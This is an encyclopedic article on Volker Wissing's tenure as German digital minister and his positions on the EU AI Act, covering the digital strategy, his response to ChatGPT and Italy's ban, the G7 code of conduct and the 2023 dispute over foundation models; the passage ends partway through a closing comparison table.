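# Volker Wissing as German digital minister and his positions on AI regulation

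## The minister, his powers and the digital strategy, 2021–2022

Volker Wissing is a German lawyer and former judge who headed the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (the digital ministry) from 8 December 2021 to 6 May 2025. He had earlier been economics minister of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. Until April 2022 he was also general secretary of the Free Democratic Party (FDP), the liberal party in Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition with the Social Democrats and the Greens. When the coalition collapsed, Wissing left the FDP on 7 November 2024 to stay in office, and he took on the justice ministry as well.

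Wissing was in office for most of the time it took to make the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. Wissing took public positions on the law but had limited power over it, because two other ministries handled it for Germany.

### Who decided what

Scholz divided up the ministries' tasks in an organisational decree on the day his government took office. The federal government set out the resulting roles on the AI Act in a written answer of 1 September 2022 to questions from the opposition CDU/CSU (Bundesregierung, 2022). The economics ministry under Robert Habeck (Greens) and the justice ministry under Marco Buschmann (FDP) jointly led for Germany in the EU's negotiating bodies, and would do so until the talks ended. Wissing's digital ministry helped work out the common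 German position and presented it in the Telecommunications Council, the meeting of national ministers responsible for the draft, but it did not lead on the substance.

The government had made Wissing's ministry responsible only for the ministers' meeting, according to the answer that the CDU/CSU cited. The CDU/CSU therefore overstated his role when it later said in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that two ministries shared the lead on paper but the digital ministry conducted the "actual negotiations" in Brussels. The complaint about slow coordination is harder to dismiss, since three ministries had to agree before Germany could take a position.

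Responsibility for other digital policies was also divided. Critics in the Bundestag counted three ministries in charge of the data strategy, and four plus the Chancellery in charge of digital identities. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, counted 45 government digital projects at Wissing's ministry, which ranked fourth behind the interior ministry with 80, research with 57 and economics with 46.

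Wissing was left with the seat in the Council, the coordination of the national digital strategy, and the digital talks of the G7 and G20. He emphasised the international role. In December 2023 a member of the Bundestag's Digital Committee complained that his ministry had played no part in the AI Act. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), Wissing replied that he had represented the government in both the G7 and the G20, and that Germany had spoken with one clear voice in the Telecommunications Council. Neither the G7 nor the G20 makes binding law. In November 2024, three months after the AI Act came into force, he became head of one of the two ministries that had led on it.

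### The AI Act as the Commission proposed it

The Commission sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. According to the German government's summary, the law would ban systems with an unacceptable risk. The usual example is the scoring of citizens by public authorities. High-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, could enter the European market if they met mandatory requirements and first passed a conformity assessment. Lower-risk systems would have at most transparency duties. A chatbot, for instance, would have to tell users that it is a machine, while a spam filter would have no new duties.

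A proposal of this kind becomes law only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on it. The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate and vote, settles its position, called a "general approach", and Parliament settles its own. Negotiators for both then meet the Commission behind closed doors in talks called the trilogue, and Parliament and the Council each hold a final vote on the compromise.

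The scheme suits products with a definite purpose, so it had no place for foundation models. These are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses; the final AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The same language model can write advertisements in one product and rank job applications in another. Under the 2021 proposal the second product would count as high-risk, but the underlying model had no intended purpose by which to classify it, and the Commission had written no separate duties for its developer. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" only in August 2021, four months after the Commission had published its proposal.

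Germany was slow to take a detailed position on any of this. The previous government had left the matter to its successor because of the 2021 election. The new government relied on the coalition agreement for its general line and quoted it in its answer. The three parties supported the AI Act and its risk-based approach, and wanted European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring by the state. They also wanted to avoid "ex-ante" regulation (duties that apply before a product reaches the market) that hampers innovation. Yet the conformity assessment for high-risk systems is such a duty. The agreement did not specify how much ex-ante regulation would be too much, so a minister could cite it in support of either lighter or stricter rules.

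By 1 September 2022 the ministries had not settled the details. The government declined to answer fourteen of the CDU/CSU's questions, including those on the definition of AI, the high-risk category and biometrics, saying that coordination was still under way.

### The Digitalstrategie

Wissing's own project was the Digitalstrategie. The cabinet adopted it on 31 August 2022 with the digital ministry in the lead, as the Bundesregierung (2022) told parliament that November. This lead role was narrow, since each ministry carried out its measures on its own responsibility and from its own budget, according to the *Digitalstrategie* (Bundesregierung, 2022). The digital ministry chaired the group of state secretaries that monitored progress.

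The government's headline goal was to move Germany into the top ten of the EU's Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI). Germany ranked 13th of the 27 member states overall, 4th for connectivity and 18th for digital public services. Wissing told the Bundestag on 22 September that Germany could not settle for 13th place, in a speech printed in the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 117-1* (2022). The government's promises for 2025 included fibre for at least half of all fixed connections and electronic patient records for at least 80 percent of people with statutory health insurance.

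Three "lever projects" had priority because the government expected other digital services to depend on them:

- fast networks and the availability of data, including links between the data pools of different sectors;
- common international technical standards, with more German influence on how they come about;
- secure digital identities and modern public registers.

AI was not a lever project. It appeared in a second list of priority themes, next to cybersecurity, disinformation and platform regulation, and then in almost every chapter. In the strategy's vision for the decade, Germany and Europe develop AI around people and the common good, stay open to different technologies, and keep reassessing the risks. The concrete commitments were these:

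| Field | What the government undertook on AI |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Work for an AI Act that favours innovation, protects fundamental rights and ensures a high level of safety; ban social scoring |
| Research | Make "AI made in Germany" a recognised seal of quality; by 2025, be at the top of Europe in AI research and among the world's five best countries at putting it into practice |
| Business | Set up AI service centres; help start-ups and smaller firms to use AI |
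| Education | Develop the learning platform KI-Campus |
| Consumers and civil society | Expand the Centre for Trustworthy AI and double its network; support AI projects for the common good |
| Disability | Advise employers and rehabilitation providers on AI-based assistive technology |
| Work | Study AI's effects through an "AI observatory"; publish at least ten good examples of human-centred AI in companies |
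| Environment and farming | Extend funding for environmental AI projects; establish methods for energy-efficient AI; open a centre for AI and big data in food and farming |
| Public administration | Use AI in employment and social services; offer one platform for AI-supported data analysis to the whole federal administration |
| Courts | Use AI to support people, who stay at the centre; build an interface for passing court data to AI services |
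| Security and defence | Use AI against disinformation campaigns and to analyse battlefield data faster |
| Rail | Use AI to plan routes and tracks |

The digital strategy's plans for AI are overwhelmingly about using it. The AI Act gets a single bullet point in the chapter on the data economy, and none of the targets for 2025 refers to it. The bullet point's wording is close to that of the coalition agreement, so it is weak evidence of what Wissing himself wanted from the law.

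Outside reviewers mostly liked the priorities but doubted the targets. Bitkom welcomed the three lever projects and the few numerical goals, such as the one for fibre, but found too many other goals too vague to measure progress against. It also found it unclear what would follow from calling something a priority, and by when. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a body of the Council of Europe, noted that critics found the strategy too vague, and it considered the timetable ambitious.

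The criticism seems fair on AI. The government set no index or measure for its goal of leading Europe in AI research. A comparison that the Bundesregierung (2025) gave parliament shows that another target became weaker over time. In the cabinet's 2022 version, the test was whether AI had spread more widely into practice, for example through the new service centres. From April 2023 the test was whether the service centres were making "an important contribution" to that, which the government could pass even if AI had not spread more widely.

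The strategy had assigned the advisory role to a "Digitalrat" (digital council), but the Beirat Digitalstrategie (digital strategy advisory board) accompanied the 18 flagship projects. It met 15 times in joint working sessions, published an assessment of each flagship project and issued a final report in December 2024. By then the board had publicly criticised its cooperation with the digital ministry and the ministry's use of its work, and the CDU/CSU asked whether the criticism was justified. In January 2025 the ministry answered for the federal government that the board had pointed to "potential for improvement" and that the cooperation had always been constructive. It also conceded that some of the strategy's 173 projects would not be finished by 2025, citing unforeseen developments. It had no figure for the programme's total cost because each ministry had to calculate its own needs.

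Wissing disputed that the strategy had lost direction. According to the Bundestag record, he told the Digital Committee in December 2023 that the government was following "a clear course" and that results were becoming more visible. He cited online car registration and the digital patient record. Both are real services, but they are not evidence of progress on the vaguer goals that Bitkom had objected to, or on AI.

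### The Council position of December 2022

The Telecommunications Council adopted its general approach to the AI Act on 6 December 2022, unanimously according to the German government. Unlike the Commission's proposal, the Council's text covered general-purpose AI. It extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses or build into high-risk products. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and specified in a separate legal act how they should work for such systems.

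Germany voted for the text and added a very short statement for the minutes, which the Council circulated on 25 November as *Erklärung Deutschlands* (Rat der Europäischen Union, 2022). In it, Germany supported the presidency's text, saw room for improvement in "individual aspects", referred to written comments it had sent on 8 November, and trusted that the negotiators would consider these carefully in the trilogue. The statement does not name the aspects or mention general-purpose AI. The CDU/CSU in the Bundestag saw it as only qualified assent and a sign of how divided the coalition was. However, a statement for the minutes does not change the text, and Germany did not delay the vote. The statement came from the whole government, so it documents the position that Wissing's ministry had to present in the Council rather than his personal view.

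Susanne Dehmel of the industry association Bitkom (2022) said on the day of the vote that the Council had improved crucial parts of the Commission's draft, but that too much attention to risks could still slow AI development in Europe.

Six days later the digital ministers of the sixteen German states went a good deal further. In the resolution of the Digitalministertreffen D16, *Positionierung der Länder gegenüber der geplanten KI-Verordnung der Europäischen Union* (2022), they urged the federal government to negotiate with more commitment, to take a more central role in shaping the law and to keep a clear focus on innovation. They pointed out that only 11 percent of German companies used AI. Most of their demands would have made the law lighter:

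- a narrower definition of AI, perhaps the OECD's, so that the law would not become a general regulation of software;
- a high-risk category that depends on the purpose of a system and the likelihood of harm as well as on the sector;
- a procedure for taking systems off the high-risk list;
- in general, no extension of compulsory outside certification, which they considered too costly for small firms.

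The states observed that commercial developers from outside Europe dominated the market for general-purpose models, and wanted the AI Act to strengthen European models, above all open-source ones. They also recognised that general-purpose models could end up in high-risk uses, even unintentionally, so they called for "suitable approval and safeguard mechanisms" with an individual risk classification. They wanted these mechanisms in the law itself, whereas the Council had left the details to a later act of the Commission.

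## The response to ChatGPT: fast rules, no bans and a global code, January to early November 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council adopted its position on the AI Act. Wissing set out his response to the technology in an interview with the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* on 16 April 2023. Most of the interview, available in full in the FDP's *WISSING-Interview* (2023), concerns online forms, digital documents and data protection, but the last few answers amount to a short programme for AI regulation.

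### The April interview

Wissing said that ChatGPT could write texts in minutes that would take people hours or days, and that AI would change life fundamentally and for the better. Because the change was coming so fast, he said, Europe had to regulate AI sensibly before it was too late, and this must not "take years again". He wanted the law to permit the use of AI only if it kept to European values such as democracy, transparency and neutrality, and he said AI systems must support people and not manipulate them.

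The interviewers then asked why the innovation had once more come from the United States. Wissing replied that Germany was at the forefront of AI development, and that regulation must therefore not go too far. Another reason, he said, was that totalitarian regimes wanted to use AI to restrict freedom, and Europe should not leave the field to them but build its own applications on a trustworthy legal basis.

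The last question was about Italy, which had just acted against ChatGPT. Wissing said a ban was "completely the wrong way". He said that if every European state followed Italy's example, nobody would develop AI applications in Europe. People would not want to give up the technology, so Europeans would have to deal with only Chinese and American systems.

Two steps in this argument are weak. Taken literally, a rule that permits AI only if it respects democracy, transparency and neutrality is stricter than the Commission's draft, which imposed no new duties on most systems. Wissing did not say how to test a language model for neutrality. The claim about Germany's position is also doubtful, at least for large models. That November, Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU told the Digital Committee that 73 percent of large models came from the United States, 15 percent from China and very few from Europe.

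On the day of the interview, Tagesspiegel (2023) reported a survey in which a majority wanted stricter rules for AI development. Wissing's demand for a European law only partly matched this view, since he spoke of rules for the use of AI and warned against too many.

### From January to April

Wissing had already warned against strict rules before the interview. He had visited OpenAI on a trip to the United States around the turn of the year. On 11 January, The Portugal News' *Embracing AI* (2023) reported that he opposed excessive restrictions on AI and expected the next language model, GPT-4, to make things possible "that will change our lives". According to another press report that month, he rejected strict regulation and favoured transparency and certification.

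The far-right AfD cited that report when it asked the government about the visit. Wissing's ministry answered on 9 March in the Bundesregierung's *Zum Textgenerator ChatGPT des Unternehmens Open AI* (2023). According to the answer, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his staff had demonstrated ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. They confirmed that they were working on watermarks that would make a text traceable to OpenAI's programs. Altman also said that training was very expensive, but the participants did not discuss the amount, origin or price of the training data. Three weeks later, the Italian authority made the use of personal data for training one of its main objections.

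The government saw great potential for language models in public administration but also listed open problems, including fundamental rights, copyright, data protection, discrimination and reliability. Five weeks before Wissing called for quick legislation, it declined to tell the AfD which risk class of the AI Act ChatGPT would fall into, because the negotiators had not settled the text. It suggested that the bodies responsible for compulsory certification under the draft law might also offer voluntary certification, which is close to what Wissing had reportedly proposed in January.

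Wissing and the state digital ministers jointly called for rapid but moderate AI regulation in Europe, according to Computer&Automation's *Digital ministers want to regulate AI quickly but moderately*. Wissing said that without AI there would be no competitiveness in the future. The word "moderate" leaves open which duties would go too far. The states' resolution of December 2022, from the Digitalministertreffen D16, had been more specific.

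### What Italy had done

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied in all member states since 2018. Italy had not passed an AI law. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles to other users. The Garante opened an urgent investigation. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT there (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*).

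On 12 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to have the order suspended (*ChatGPT*, 2023). Access returned on 28 April, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

| The Garante's finding in March | Its condition in April | OpenAI's response by 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not inform people whose data it collected | Publish a clear notice and show it before registration | Expanded its privacy policy and linked it from the sign-up page |
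| It had no proper legal basis for training on personal data | Stop relying on a contract with the user; rely on consent or "legitimate interest"; let people object | Gave people, including all European users, online forms to opt out |
| ChatGPT produced false information about people | Let people have it corrected or, failing that, erased | Introduced a way to have inaccurate information erased |
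| Nothing kept out children under 13 | Ask for users' age at once; submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May | Had yet to introduce age verification |

Wissing objected to a ban, but the Italian measure turned out to be an interruption of about four weeks, with conditions for ending it. Those conditions were public four days before his interview appeared, although he may have spoken to the newspaper earlier. Many of the changes OpenAI made in response also applied across Europe. If other states had copied Italy, they might well have obtained similar changes without losing ChatGPT for long.

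His prediction about European developers is harder to judge. The Garante's objection about training data would apply equally to a German company that trained a model on personal data, and a small firm might struggle more than OpenAI did to survive a sudden stop. But the Garante accepted "legitimate interest" as a possible legal basis, so it did not rule out training without each person's consent.

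The case went on for three more years. In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI 15 million euros, and it announced the fine that December. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the fine was mainly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and for a lack of transparency. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The decision had been the only final GDPR enforcement decision of its kind in Europe, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

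The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned the Garante's competence, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. Other national authorities had done so.

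Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling may leave a gap, because Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted that an appeal to Italy's supreme court was still possible in June 2026.

The situation Wissing warned of, in which every state followed Italy, never came about. The case much better supports a complaint he made earlier in the same interview, that the data protection authorities of the German states reached different decisions. He wanted a central body to have a stronger role. The Italian fine failed over much the same problem at the European level. A quick AI Act would not have solved it, because the GDPR continues to apply alongside the AI Act.

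### The G7 code of conduct

Wissing had a more direct role in the G7, where his ministry represented Germany on digital policy. Japan chaired the group in 2023. The digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April, two weeks after the interview, and agreed to work on making their countries' AI rules compatible. In May the heads of government launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI. The ministers agreed in September to draw up a code of conduct for developers, and the leaders published it on 30 October.

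The code consists of eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models. Developers should:

- identify and reduce risks before and after release, with outside testing as one of the means, and watch for misuse;
- publish what their systems can do, where they fail and which uses are appropriate;
- share information about incidents with governments, researchers and other companies;
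- adopt and disclose a risk management policy, and protect their models against theft and attack;
- where technically feasible, help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks;
- protect personal data and intellectual property in the material they use.

The remaining actions concern safety research, the use of AI for problems such as climate change and health, and international technical standards. The code is voluntary, so the G7 cannot fine a company that ignores it. The leaders promised only to develop ways of monitoring compliance. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a voluntary reporting scheme for this purpose.

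According to the Bundestag record, Wissing gave the Digital Committee two reasons for the code in December 2023. He said that it created a level playing field between countries, and that the security risks of AI could be controlled well only at the global level, not by Europe or a single state. The second reason has some force because models cross borders easily, but the G7 does not include China, one of the two countries whose systems he had feared would dominate Europe. A voluntary code also does little to level the field between companies that follow it and those that do not. The code did suit his wish to avoid excessive regulation, and Germany, France and Italy had proposed codes of conduct for foundation models in their joint paper of November 2023.

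He also told the committee that he had personally proposed drawing up such a code at the G7 digital ministers' conference, partly to prepare the deliberations on the AI Act. He was answering a complaint that his ministry had played no part in the law, so he had a reason to make his role sound large. A month earlier, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), other FDP politicians had described the German role differently. Daniela Kluckert, a parliamentary state secretary in his ministry, said that Germany had initiated the Hiroshima process. The FDP member Maximilian Mordhorst said more modestly that Wissing had helped to push the code forward.

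The G7 published its statements jointly and did not credit the idea to any minister. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, also promoted it. On 31 May 2023, after talks between the EU and the United States, she announced that a draft of a voluntary code could be ready within weeks. Wissing may well have made the proposal in a ministers' meeting, but there is no good evidence that he was the first to do so or that the code would not exist without him.

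### The British summit

Two days after the G7 published the code, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The British government wanted to discuss the gravest risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. On the first day, digital ministers from 28 countries met with companies, researchers and civil society groups. On the second day, heads of government met in a smaller group, with Habeck representing Scholz, while the ministers held further sessions of their own. Benjamin Brake, head of the digital ministry's department for digital and data policy, stood in for Wissing that day.

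The participating states, including China, endorsed a declaration on identifying and containing the risks of highly capable systems. They had agreed on the text beforehand, and the EU had negotiated for its members, so Germany did not negotiate it directly with China or other non-EU countries. The summit also set up an expert panel led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Germany nominated Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence to the panel.

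Kluckert and Brake reported to the Digital Committee on 15 November. When Mordhorst asked how much the participants had talked about the opportunities of AI, Kluckert answered that stressing them had been particularly important to Wissing. Brake said the ministry had worked hard for this before the summit. The ministers held a session on opportunities on the second day, and the Germans used it to talk about health. But Brake conceded that the summit had focused mainly on risks, some of them far in the future.

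According to the Bundestag record, Anna Christmann, who represented the economics ministry, told the committee that Habeck, like Wissing, had pressed for the leaders' summary to mention opportunities at the start. She called this the line of the whole government. Committee members disagreed about what the summit had neglected. Parsa Marvi of the SPD relayed civil society groups' criticism that the declaration dealt with distant risks but too little with present ones. Christmann agreed that governments also had to watch the effects of existing models closely.

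Kluckert said the aims of international talks were to find a form of regulation and to prevent a race to regulate. The AfD member Barbara Benkstein quoted Wissing as saying that a contest for the strictest rules would bring massive economic disadvantages. She also asked whether Germany planned an AI safety institute like those Britain and the United States had announced, and Kluckert said it did not.

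Mordhorst asked whether the summit would affect the AI Act negotiations. Christmann thought the influence was mainly in the other direction, since the European law had helped start the international debate. She also answered the questions about foundation models, rather than Wissing's deputy, because the digital ministry was not in charge of the AI Act.

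## The dispute over foundation models, November and December 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the trilogue negotiators had to combine two ways of regulating general-purpose AI. The Council's text set duties for general-purpose systems, which are finished products such as ChatGPT. In June Parliament had added duties for the developers of foundation models, such as the GPT-4 model behind ChatGPT, regardless of how others used the models. In November Germany, France and Italy objected to binding rules for the models themselves, and Wissing defended that position in public.

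### The tiered rules and the breakdown of 10 November

After a trilogue meeting on 24 October, a compromise seemed close. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, by the lawyers Kohn and van Neerven (2023), reports that Parliament gave up its plan to treat all foundation models alike and accepted tiered rules. Every developer would have some duties, and the developers of the most powerful models, who were mostly outside Europe, would have more.

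Spain, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states, put this into a draft on 5 November. All developers would have to document what their models could do and where they failed, and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and meet auditing obligations. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists reviews before release among the stricter duties under discussion. The Council and Parliament still disagreed about who would decide which models were the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted them in the law itself.

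IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that several large member states, including France and Germany, asked for the whole approach to be withdrawn at a technical meeting on 10 November. Parliament's representatives walked out, reportedly two hours before the meeting was due to end. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room he would have put the chances of success at "maybe 0% or 10%".

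France and Germany argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Mangin reports in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that they also argued on principle that the law should be based on the risk of AI systems, not of the models underneath.

Kohn and van Neerven call this a U-turn, which is only partly fair to Germany. Its position in November 2023 was close to the Council text it had voted for in December 2022, which dealt with general-purpose systems and had no separate chapter on models. But less than four weeks before what was supposed to be the last trilogue meeting, Germany reversed the compromise that Spain had been building since October.

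### The joint paper

The three governments circulated their alternative on 18 November. It was a "non-paper", an informal statement of position with no legal force. In it, the governments of Italy, France and Germany, in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), supported the AI Act as a whole and accepted rules for general-purpose systems. For foundation models they rejected "un-tested norms" and any division into two tiers. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, which would work as follows:

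- Developers would follow codes of conduct, which could build on the G7 principles that Wissing had promoted.
- They would have to publish a model card for each foundation model. It would explain how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments gave examples from current industry practice: the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
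- A governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public.
- There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up sanctions after a further analysis and impact assessment.

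Only the model card was mandatory, and a developer who refused to publish one would at first face only bad publicity. The governments did not say how long the observation period would last. They also tied later sanctions to breaches of transparency, so a developer who published an honest card for an unsafe model would not face them.

France, Germany and Italy opposed tiered rules, even though these would have put the heaviest duties on American companies. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the large ones had to follow binding rules. They therefore wanted the same light rules for everyone.

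The proposal was badly received in Parliament, where an official told Euractiv (2023) that it was "a declaration of war". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already said on 15 November that leaving the matter to later decisions by other bodies was possible but not what Parliament wanted, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

### "Applications and not the technology"

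Wissing gave the German position its best-known wording when he told Reuters that Europe needed to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to be in the world's top AI league (quoted in The Decoder). The joint paper contains almost the same phrase. According to BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*, the economics ministry took this line together with Wissing's ministry.

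The argument starts from the original design of the AI Act, which regulated systems according to their use. Regulating a tool that ranks job applicants addresses the danger there and leaves harmless uses of the same model alone. Wissing added a practical reason in the Digital Committee on 13 December, saying that nobody could foresee the effects of rules for such a fast-changing technology and that ill-suited rules could drive developers away.

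Some faults, however, originate in the model and pass into every product built on it. The company that sells the product did not choose the training data and often cannot inspect it. The three governments partly conceded this, because they wanted their codes of conduct to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", which is a requirement for the technology regardless of its application.

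Wissing then suggested regulating models after all, through standards bodies, as Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023) reported on 26 November. In many areas of EU product law, legislators set a general requirement and standards bodies work out the technical details. Franziska Brantner, parliamentary state secretary in the economics ministry, later told the Digital Committee that this procedure requires companies, consumers and other groups from the member states to reach a consensus, which she said was not entirely trivial.

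Standards are easier to revise than a law, which fits Wissing's worry about fast change, although reaching consensus on them also takes time. A standard for models still regulates the technology, however. Developers could also ignore it unless they had a legal duty to follow it, and the only duty the joint paper proposed was the model card.

### A hiring tool under both schemes

On 19 November the Commission proposed softer tiers, with model cards and codes of practice, but a technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day Spain sent the member states a new text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which kept the tiers.

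A small firm that used another company's large model to build software for ranking job applicants would have duties of its own under either scheme, because the AI Act treats such software as high-risk.

| Task | Joint paper | Spanish text of 28 November |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | The developer, following a code of conduct and industry practice | The developer, using standardised methods |
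| Document the model | The developer, on a model card | The developer, in technical documentation and in information for firms that build on the model |
| Test and document the hiring tool | The small firm | The small firm |
| Answer for poor information about the model | The developer, through publicity but at first without sanctions | The developer, to a new AI Office in the Commission with powers of enforcement |
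| Answer for the hiring tool | The small firm | The small firm |

If the tool ranks women lower because of a bias in the model, the small firm has to deal with it under either proposal, but the help it can demand differs. Under the joint paper, the firm could read the model card, but its contents would largely depend on developers' existing habits. If the card did not cover job applications, the firm would have to run its own tests, and it could report the developer only if the card broke the code. Under the Spanish text, the developer would have to give the firm enough information to understand the model's limits and meet its own legal duties, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

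Brantner made much the same point on 13 December. She said that smaller companies working in high-risk areas may be liable for their products, so they must be able to get the relevant information. This is an argument for enforceable duties on model developers, and against the weakest part of the paper her government had signed.

The upper tier matters less to the small firm. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. A biased ranking of applicants would normally fall under the lower tier and the high-risk rules.

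### Objections and the government's answers

Germany's data protection authorities joined Parliament in opposing self-regulation and called for rules on foundation models, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 30 November. The three governments' paper had pointed out that the AI Act would add to existing law, including the GDPR, and the Italian case had shown that the GDPR can apply to the training of a model. But the GDPR covers only personal data, and the authorities that enforce it evidently did not think it was enough.

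Legal scholars had proposed binding rules for models well before November. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, had described a three-layer structure in a statement to the Bundestag. The first layer consisted of minimum standards for all foundation models. The government answered that such norms were untested and that codes could keep up better. Brantner told the committee that codes of practice could hopefully be developed further more quickly than legislation. Speed of revision is a real advantage, but it does not require voluntary compliance, because legislators can impose a duty and leave the details to a code.

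The Mozilla Foundation proposed such a compromise, with tiers and proportionate duties, and exceptions for cases such as a small company or research organisation releasing an open-source model. This would have addressed the three governments' concern about burdens on small developers, but not their concern that customers might trust exempt companies less.

Kohn and van Neerven wrote that the governments had changed course under pressure from national AI companies. This charge of lobbying concerned in particular Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, which feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha had recently secured funding commitments of 500 million dollars. The governments wrote openly that they wanted "European players" to emerge in the global race. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a head of department in the justice ministry,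 told the committee that the governments had chosen self-regulation for models because the field was especially dynamic.

The companies' interest and the governments' position coincided, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not refute it. German industry was not united against a compromise. The German AI Association (2023) welcomed the efforts to find a middle way between the joint paper and Parliament's position.

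### Precision before speed

The ministers met in the Telecommunications Council on Tuesday 5 December, the day before the decisive trilogue began. *Wissing on the regulation of AI* quotes Wissing as saying, before what was apparently this meeting in Brussels, that "precision and international coordination take precedence over speed." He warned that a mistake could lead the technology to bypass Europe, which would then have to import it. Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023) reported that he and his French counterpart stressed how much work remained, while Spain's chief negotiator, Carme Artigas, was confident.

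In April Wissing had wanted Europe to regulate AI before it was too late. He still feared dependence on imported technology, but he now saw a hasty law as the greater danger. The change makes sense if he thought the proposed rules for models were worse than a delay. But a delay was risky because European Parliament elections were due in June 2024.

Wissing seems to have accepted even the possibility that the AI Act would fail. According to the Bundestag record, the AfD member Barbara Benkstein put a remark of his to the economics and justice ministries on 13 December. By her account, he had said before the trilogue that a possible failure of the act would be, in her words, "less dramatic" (by implication, than a bad law), and that getting it right was what mattered. Brantner did not dispute this. She said Wissing was "absolutely right" that the result had to be good, and that it was better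 to keep negotiating than to accept something bad, which is a milder position than being willing to let the law fail.

Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, took the opposite view. In the Bavarian government's *Vor der EU-Entscheidung zu KI* (2023), he warned on 4 December that failure would amount to a declaration of bankruptcy by the EU, when the White House had issued an order on powerful models and Britain had held its summit. A year earlier the digital ministers of all the German states had asked for a lighter law, so a minister could favour less regulation and still worry about having no law.

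### Who made the German position

At the same hearing Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU asked which ministry had written the joint paper. Brantner said it began when the three countries' economics ministers met in Rome and agreed to set out a common position, and that the federal government then worked on it jointly. Meyer-Cabri added that the whole government had coordinated the paper, rather than one ministry writing it and then agreeing it with France and Italy, and that the three countries had sent it to the Spanish presidency.

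The initiative therefore came from Habeck's side of the government, and Wissing's ministry was one of several that had to agree. Both witnesses came from the ministries in charge and had an interest in presenting a united front, but their account fits the division of powers in place since 2022. Meyer-Cabri also said that Wissing had formulated the government's general direction on its behalf. This makes Wissing an authorised spokesman for the position but not its author, although it matched what he had been saying about excessive regulation since January.

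Benkstein asked why Germany's scepticism had come so late. Meyer-Cabri answered that the government had always supported an AI Act and had wanted self-regulation only for models. Benkstein also asked about the ill feeling the initiative had caused. Evelyn Graß of the economics ministry replied that she did not know what ill feeling Benkstein meant.

### The agreement of 8 December

The negotiators reached a political agreement on the evening of 8 December, after 36 hours of talks by the count of Taylor Wessing (2023). The German ministries did not yet have the full text when they testified five days later, so they gave a provisional account. The main points compare with the joint paper as follows:

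| Issue | Joint paper | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for models | Model cards and codes of conduct | Legal transparency duties for developers, with an exemption for open-source models |
| Tiers | None | Two, with extra duties for models with systemic risk |
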